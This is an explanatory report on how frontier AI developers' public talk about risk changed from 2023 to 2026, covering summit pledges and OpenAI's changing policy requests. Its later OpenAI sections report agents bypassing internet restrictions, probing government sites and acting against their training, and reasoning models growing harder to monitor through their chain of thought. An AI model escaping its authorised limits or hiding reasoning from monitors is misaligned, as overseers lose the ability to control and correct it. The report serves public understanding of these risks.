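# How frontier AI companies have talked about risk, 2023 to 2026

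## What the companies signed and pledged, 2023 to 2025

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. Their leaders have talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years, though not always in the same terms. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By February 2025, when governments and companies met in Paris, most large developers were stressing economic opportunity, competitiveness and national security. In 2026 several of them returned to warnings and asked for a slower pace. Politics, commercial interest, new evidence about the technology, or some combination of these could explain the shifts. The documents that the companies signed between 2023 and 2025 provide a starting point for testing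 these explanations.

Six US companies dominate the public argument about AI risk. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude. Google develops its Gemini models mainly through Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built the Llama models and let outsiders download them. Microsoft has been OpenAI's main partner and also trains its own models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. All six took part in the pledges at the international summits of 2023 and 2024, so each had a position on record before the political climate shifted. All six are also subject to the same federal government, so a change of president affected them all on the same day. Amazon joined all the pledges too, but its executives have played a smaller part in the dispute over catastrophic risk. Developers such as Mistral in France and Zhipu in China face different governments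 and pressures.

### Terms, and what a statement can reveal

Risk rhetoric means what a company and its leaders say in public about the dangers of AI, whatever they believe in private. Framing is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first, whether danger, opportunity, or rivalry with China. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. People who worry about it usually have either misuse or loss of control in mind. Misuse means using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

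Governments make much the same distinction. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, distinguishes intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system does what people want of it. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024) reports that countries at a summit in Seoul half a year later described the second danger more concretely. They were concerned about systems able "to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or by copying and adapting themselves. The distinction matters when reading companies' statements because a company can warn strongly about hackers and bioweapons without discussing systems that escape correction. Someone comparing that company's speeches over time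 might mistake a change in the kind of risk it discusses for a change in how concerned it is.

A public statement can reveal a belief about danger, an emphasis, a policy request or a commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voiced a belief when he told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He made a policy request when he supported requiring developers of the largest models to hold a government licence. Emphasis is the share of attention a speaker gives each subject, and a chief executive who spends twenty minutes on medical breakthroughs and one minute on catastrophe may hold the same beliefs as a rival who does the reverse. A commitment is a promise about the company's own conduct, such as testing a model before release, and outsiders can at least partly check whether the company kept it.

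These four can change independently. A company may stop asking for licences but still fear the harms they were meant to prevent, or its leader may talk only about opportunity while its staff carry out every test they promised. Belief is the hardest of the four to observe. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Kevin Roose, 2023), a New York Times report on the extinction statement, quoted the statement's organiser, Dan Hendrycks, calling it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their worries only in private. If Hendrycks was right, silence before May 2023 was poor evidence that leaders were unworried, and silence in 2025 should be read with the same caution.

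### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published the 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. It then reached the large laboratories, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

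The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite people who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them, and that a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that people object to small details in a longer text, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. According to its preface, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also aimed to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge requires that people who hold a view also know that others hold it. Researchers who think that only a handful of colleagues share their worry have reason to keep quiet, and a public list of names removes that reason.

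Who signed varied a good deal by company:

- **OpenAI:** Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.
- **Anthropic:** the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei. An archived copy from the following day, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), also includes the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.
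- **Google:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim, respectively chief executive, chief AGI scientist and chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of the parent company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks.) Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not appear among the prominent names.
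- **Microsoft:** the chief technology officer Kevin Scott and the chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, but not, among the prominent names, the chief executive Satya Nadella.
- **Meta:** no one from the leadership, as the press release pointed out. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, had not signed either.
- **xAI:** the current list includes the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk, who did not sign, announced the company only in July 2023, so the center must have added those affiliations afterwards.

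The common claim that "the industry" warned of extinction in 2023 therefore fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind well, but the others only loosely. At the two older technology companies, people responsible for research signed but the chief executives did not. Meta's leaders gave no extinction warning in 2023, so a later emphasis on opportunity there needs less explanation than the same emphasis at OpenAI. The signatures also belonged to individuals, some of whom later changed jobs. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI and took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI division in 2024.

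In terms of the four categories, the signatories expressed and strongly emphasized a belief that the risk is serious enough to rank with nuclear war. They made no commitment and asked only that the risk be made a priority. They did not specify whether extinction would come through misuse or loss of control. Meyer thought this vagueness explained who had signed. In his view, the statement made the technology seem powerful without limiting what the leaders could do later. He also repeated an older complaint that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from the propaganda and bias that people already suffer. The linguist Emily Bender made the same point when she urged people to worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI instead of about Skynet, the killer AI in the *Terminator* films.

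Meyer's suspicion gains some support from the response to two open letters that asked the companies for a substantial sacrifice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, including Musk, but few were from the leading laboratories, and Altman objected that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. In October 2025 the institute circulated a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that the signatories included six current staff members of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind, but no corporate leaders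 from those companies and nobody from Meta or xAI.

Chief executives signed the 2023 warning, which committed them to nothing, but signed neither of the two letters that called for a stop. Their absence from the 2025 list does not show that they had stopped believing in the danger, because the 2025 letter called for a ban and the 2023 warning did not. A person might think extinction a real possibility and still oppose a ban, for instance because they expect less careful rivals to ignore it.

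### Three rounds of pledges

On 21 July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies about their own conduct. The US privacy organisation EPIC lists them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but xAI was not one of them.

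The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The most important concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders do this before major releases, and to look in particular at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattacks, at a model's use of tools and physical systems, at its capacity to copy itself, and at bias and discrimination. They also promised to:

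- share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar means to show that AI made a picture or recording;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
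- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market in July 2023. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. The drafters described at length what a company should test for, but never what it must do if a test went badly.

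Britain hosted the next round, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, agreed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The companies did not sign it, but on the second day all six joined ten governments and the European Union for a session on testing, in which China did not take part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted responsibility for running safety tests, and governments for ensuring that outsiders ran tests as well. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute for that purpose.

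The published summary of the pledge does not specify which models a company would hand over, at what stage, or what would happen after a bad result. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes a firmer commitment by four developers to open their systems to testing before release, but cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which filled the gap left by the White House text. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 companies, including all six US developers, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit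 2024* (2024) includes a February 2025 update to the list.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, a company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. As a hypothetical example, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen unless it can reliably block such requests. The company then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold and what it will do if they fail. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system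 at all". The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France.

This was the first time the companies had jointly accepted a condition under which they would stop. But each company wrote its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". It could change its approach if it explained the change publicly, and could withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information. No one outside the company had the power to enforce any of this. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had signed the extinction statement, welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The sixteen companies, including xAI, which had been missing in 2023, also affirmed the practices in the White House list almost item by item.

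The companies' framing already differed at Seoul. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement for the British press release to promote the company's newest open model and argue for wide access to the technology. Hendrycks, by then xAI's safety adviser, said the commitments laid a foundation for domestic regulation. Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to the framework her company had adopted the year before. None of them mentioned extinction. The word is also absent from the White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts, which refer instead to "severe" or "catastrophic" risks. Between May 2023 and May 2024, public language about risk became milder even as the companies made stricter promises.

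### Paris, February 2025

France held the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and called it the AI Action Summit. The countries at Bletchley had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the Seoul summit's title had already dropped the word "safety", and the French agenda was much broader. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and wide access to AI, and puts attendance at over 1,000. France used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

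The title "AI Action Summit" predates the new US administration, with which many people associate this turn. It appears in the British press release from Seoul in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. European hosts had already begun to move away from safety as the organising theme, and the Trump administration then pushed much further in the same direction.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told an AI summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The law firm Mintz summarised his four priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, ridding AI of ideological bias, and making it grow in a way that helps workers (*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews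 AI Priorities*, 2025). Vance said no one would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and that it would take building, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned other countries that partnership with authoritarian suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (quoted by DW).

*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion column, quotes the one reservation in Vance's speech, that his argument did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". The US government nonetheless now treated talk of danger as an obstacle, whereas the previous administration had gathered the companies at the White House to make promises about it. President Emmanuel Macron, who spoke after Vance had left, also wanted less red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without some regulation.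 Several of the companies commented on the summit, and their responses differed sharply.

At the close of the summit, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, India and Japan, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity and diversity. A British spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". Britain thus found the declaration too weak on the kind of subject it had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit. These explanations do not suggest a joint rejection of AI safety.

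The main events in order, with the part that the six companies played:

| Date | Event | Part played by the six companies | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft signed; Meta's did not; xAI had not yet launched | Extinction risk as a global priority; no promises |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | All except xAI | Test new models, report on them, protect their weights |
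| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley session on testing | All six | Work with governments on tests before and after release |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | All six, among 16 companies | Publish thresholds; stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit | No joint pledge on the scale of Seoul | Vance on opportunity; US and UK refuse to sign the declaration |
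| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | No corporate leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |

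## OpenAI, from licensing to limits on superintelligence

In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that companies like his should need a licence. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that such a requirement would be "disastrous". In November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI changed direction twice in three and a half years but kept some of its arguments throughout.

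### Licences and a nuclear-style watchdog, 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" and suggested combining licences with compulsory testing for models above a capability threshold. His written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, was a little softer, offering registration as an alternative to licensing. He was firmer when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do in the government's place. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that he wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences and enforce safety standards. He also told the chairman,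 Richard Blumenthal, that independent audits of models were very important.

Altman was less direct about the danger that licences would prevent. Blumenthal read out his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and wondered whether he had meant the loss of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. SecurityWeek reported that Altman later proposed that the agency block models able to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning models that copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. He raised loss of control as a reason for licensing only under questioning. In his opening statement, he reassured the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed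 the risks. He also told them that American leadership was critical if powerful AI was to reflect democratic values, an argument he later put first.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote much more openly about the danger in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that because such systems might threaten humanity's existence, governments could not wait for harm before acting.

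They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. An AI equivalent would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could release a system. It could find these projects by tracking computing power and electricity use. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write those parts into law.

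The proposal's main strength was its narrow scope. Models below the threshold, including those of start-ups and open-source projects, would need no licence or audit, because OpenAI considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The international body would concentrate on existential risk and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. However, OpenAI did not say where the threshold should lie, so nobody could tell which company would be the first to need permission.

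"Governance of superintelligence" also explained why OpenAI would not stop. It argued that the benefits were too large, the cost of building superintelligence was falling, and more groups were trying every year, so preventing it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Someone who accepts this reasoning can support strict controls and still keep building. They can also use it to argue for building faster, because if superintelligence is coming anyway, it matters a great deal who builds it first.

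### Leadership before licences, 2024 and early 2025

Altman made that second argument in a Washington Post opinion article in July 2024, *Who will control the future of AI?* He saw only two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and one in which authoritarian governments do. He asked for stronger protection against the theft of AI technology, more data centres and electricity, and a clear policy on exports. He still wanted international rules on safety, but the nuclear watchdog was now only one of several possible models, along with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names.

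Altman now stressed the danger of the wrong government controlling AI, where he had earlier stressed the danger of an AI system escaping its makers. The two worries are compatible, and there is a reasonable case for putting rivalry first, because a country needs a comfortable lead over its rival to have time for careful testing. But the lead helps safety only if the country is willing to give up some of it to be cautious, and Altman did not say when it should. The month after the article appeared, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.

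In September 2024 Altman published an essay on his personal website, *The Intelligence Age*, which was mostly about prosperity. He wrote that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, so the forecast was close to the ten-year horizon he had given in May 2023. But he gave much less space to the technology's dangers than he had then. He mainly discussed upheaval in the labour market and a shortage of computing power that would make AI a tool for the rich. He did not mention extinction, a risk he had ranked with nuclear war sixteen months earlier.

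Altman took a similar line around the Paris summit of February 2025. In the French newspaper Le Monde he argued that Europeans who wanted growth and jobs would have to let innovators and builders get on with their work. In his blog post *Three Observations*, he wrote that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold every year. He acknowledged in passing that safety would probably require some major and unpopular limits, but he preferred to give individuals more power to use the technology as it advanced. That acknowledgement is some evidence that he still believed AI was dangerous.

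### The two Senate testimonies

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance. His statements at the two hearings can be compared because the settings were similar.

| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Title of hearing | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation |
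| Chairman's opening theme | Congress acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake | The United States must beat China and should regulate lightly |
| Altman on approval before release | In favour, above a threshold of capability | "Disastrous" |
| Altman on outside checks | Independent audits are very important | Government standards can help but are not needed |
| Main request | Licences, testing, safety requirements | Investment in energy, chips and data centres; regulation that does not slow companies down |
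| Main reason | Models will become more powerful and riskier | The United States should lead this revolution as it led the internet |

In his 2025 opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, contrasted American entrepreneurial freedom with what he called Europe's command and control policies. He criticised the Biden administration for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, and called the many people in the industry who had supported this approach foolish. Altman had supported licences and audits before the Judiciary subcommittee two years earlier, but he did not defend them in his opening remarks. He said he had found Cruz's words very inspiring, reported that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and described the data centre OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas.

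Accounts of the "disastrous" remark differ slightly. Tech Policy Press summarised Altman as rejecting proposals that would make developers vet their systems before releasing them. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a summary in which Altman was rejecting government approval before release. The difference matters because OpenAI already tested its own models before release, and Altman had boasted in 2023 of spending more than six months on GPT-4. He was more likely rejecting government approval, which is very close to what he had proposed in 2023, since an agency that licenses a model's release has to approve it first.

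The two positions can be reconciled. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only above a threshold, and a person can support checks on a few extremely powerful models while opposing a European-style regime for everyone. He could also point out that needing government approval is a greater disadvantage when competitors are close behind. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described a hearing focused on the race with China, with largely friendly and deferential lawmakers. But Altman did not ask for a narrower version of his licensing scheme in his opening statement. Since he had never defined the threshold, nobody could check whether the models of 2025 fell below it.

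Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. One exchange suggests that the mood alone did not dictate every answer, since the other three witnesses faced the same chairman and answered more cautiously than Altman. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards body, to support standards for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records a plain yes from Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Altman said "I don't think we need it", then added that it could be helpful.

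Altman's testimony at the two hearings is strong evidence that his policy requests changed. He had moved from asking the government to require permission to warning against such a requirement. The testimony is weak evidence of what he believed about the risk, because he was answering different questions before different committees and neither hearing required him to estimate how dangerous AI would become.

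### The return of the slowdown, November 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI began to write about severe danger again before the incidents of 2026. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. OpenAI published this six months after Altman had praised Cruz's speech, under the same US president.

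Altman returned to the idea in a more cautious form on 26 April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Most of the text concerns wide access to AI and the infrastructure to provide it. Under resilience, however, Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say how to recognise such a period. He also recalled that OpenAI had once hesitated to release GPT-2, an early model that was weak by later standards, and called that worry misplaced. The episode led OpenAI to adopt iterative deployment, a policy of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each.

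On 8 June Altman went further in *Built for broad benefit*, written with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should continue to decide what is worth doing. They also revived the 2023 proposal for an international organisation, with the more specific purpose of letting the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They thought commercial and national competition made it hard for any one developer to slow down alone. In 2024 Altman had treated competition with authoritarian states as a reason to build faster, but he now treated competition as a problem that only an agreement could solve.

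They also expected AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder compared this with the goal OpenAI set in October 2025, a fully autonomous AI researcher, and left open whether the more modest wording had technical or social reasons. OpenAI was still working towards the kind of acceleration that it wanted the world to be able to slow.

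On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) tried to justify this combination in *An Alien Mind*, the most detailed account of danger by any OpenAI leader in these years. He expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and worried that nobody was prepared for the result. His argument centers on two technical problems: how to give AI systems good values and how to tell whether that has worked.

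Developers mainly use two methods to instil values in a model. In one, they reward it during training when its actions fit a written set of principles. This works well on average, but the model may behave badly in situations its training did not cover. Pachocki gave the example of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. In the other method, developers build on the better examples of human behaviour in the model's training text. Heavy training on very hard goals can later weaken the values learned this way, and the model learns to twist its decent-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

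OpenAI mainly checks its models through chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. If developers reward only the result and never the written steps, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the steps, so a monitor that reads them can catch those intentions. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

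The best argument Pachocki knew for continuing anyway was that other people's AI systems would soon be able to break into all but the most secure computers, and that defenders would need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect them. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He defended OpenAI's focus on self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the frontier, but said that greatly accelerating such research was not necessarily the right collective choice. He wanted "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those bars existed.

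In a second post that day, OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours. Self-improvement with little human help was still a forecast, and Pachocki was asking for rules in advance, as OpenAI had in 2023.

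Three days later OpenAI pressed for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company was again asking for binding rules, sixteen months after the "disastrous" remark. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called later that month for the industry to slow down, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and backed access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He had called outside checks very important in 2023 and was now asking for them again. On 14 September he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if a single person or company gained too much power, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

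### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI could cite its own conduct in support of these statements. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, intended to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

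In September OpenAI began a broader pause, suspending training, evaluation and any use of outside tools for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press connected it to incidents in the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). At the end of the month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters attributed this to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

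These decisions are better evidence than an essay, because a company that delays a product gives something up. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published two months later, OpenAI described the September pause as a real competitive cost. Nobody outside OpenAI has quantified that cost, though, and the pauses had another explanation besides principle. A company whose agents have just escaped their restrictions has to repair its systems before it can safely run them, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The shelved release is stronger evidence because OpenAI held back a finished model over a tendency it had found in its own tests.

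The pauses did not amount to a general slowdown either. OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. By 22 November it was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a still stronger internal model. It may have done much of the basic training for those models before September, so it did not necessarily break its word. But the measurements show that this kind of pause left the company's progress largely intact.

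### Limits relative to people

*People must remain in control of the future* appeared on 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

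The principle of a limit relative to people goes beyond anything in OpenAI's earlier proposals. In 2023 Altman and his co-authors suggested a cap on the speed of progress, which would have let AI eventually reach any level. In 2026 he and Brockman proposed a cap on the level itself, even if researchers learned to align AI perfectly, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. A well-meaning adviser can be so much cleverer than the people it advises that they can't notice its honest mistakes and have no real basis for refusing its recommendations.

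Common standards would also address the problem of cautious developers losing ground to reckless ones. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors applied similar rules. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that he was not naturally excited about limits. He expected difficulties with monitoring and alignment to be the constraint at first, but said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

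#### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one eight days earlier. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a huge body of text and code. Perplexity measures how well they do it on material that they have not seen. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

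log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is exactly 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

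Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures. The table below converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
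| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Small steps on this scale have come with large changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would arrive at which score, so Pachocki wanted to set a limit before the next step. He thought AI-assisted research could produce a rush of improvements in basic training as early as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. He therefore asked developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

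Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduced. Developers test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after basic training, above all step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, their scores will fall more slowly, while each small fall may correspond to a larger jump in ability.

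The omission of reasoning is the most serious of these for a safety limit. Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers could get around a perplexity limit by leaving the base model unchanged and putting their effort into later training. Pachocki concedes the point with the phrase "and other measurements", but he and his colleagues have not specified what those should be.

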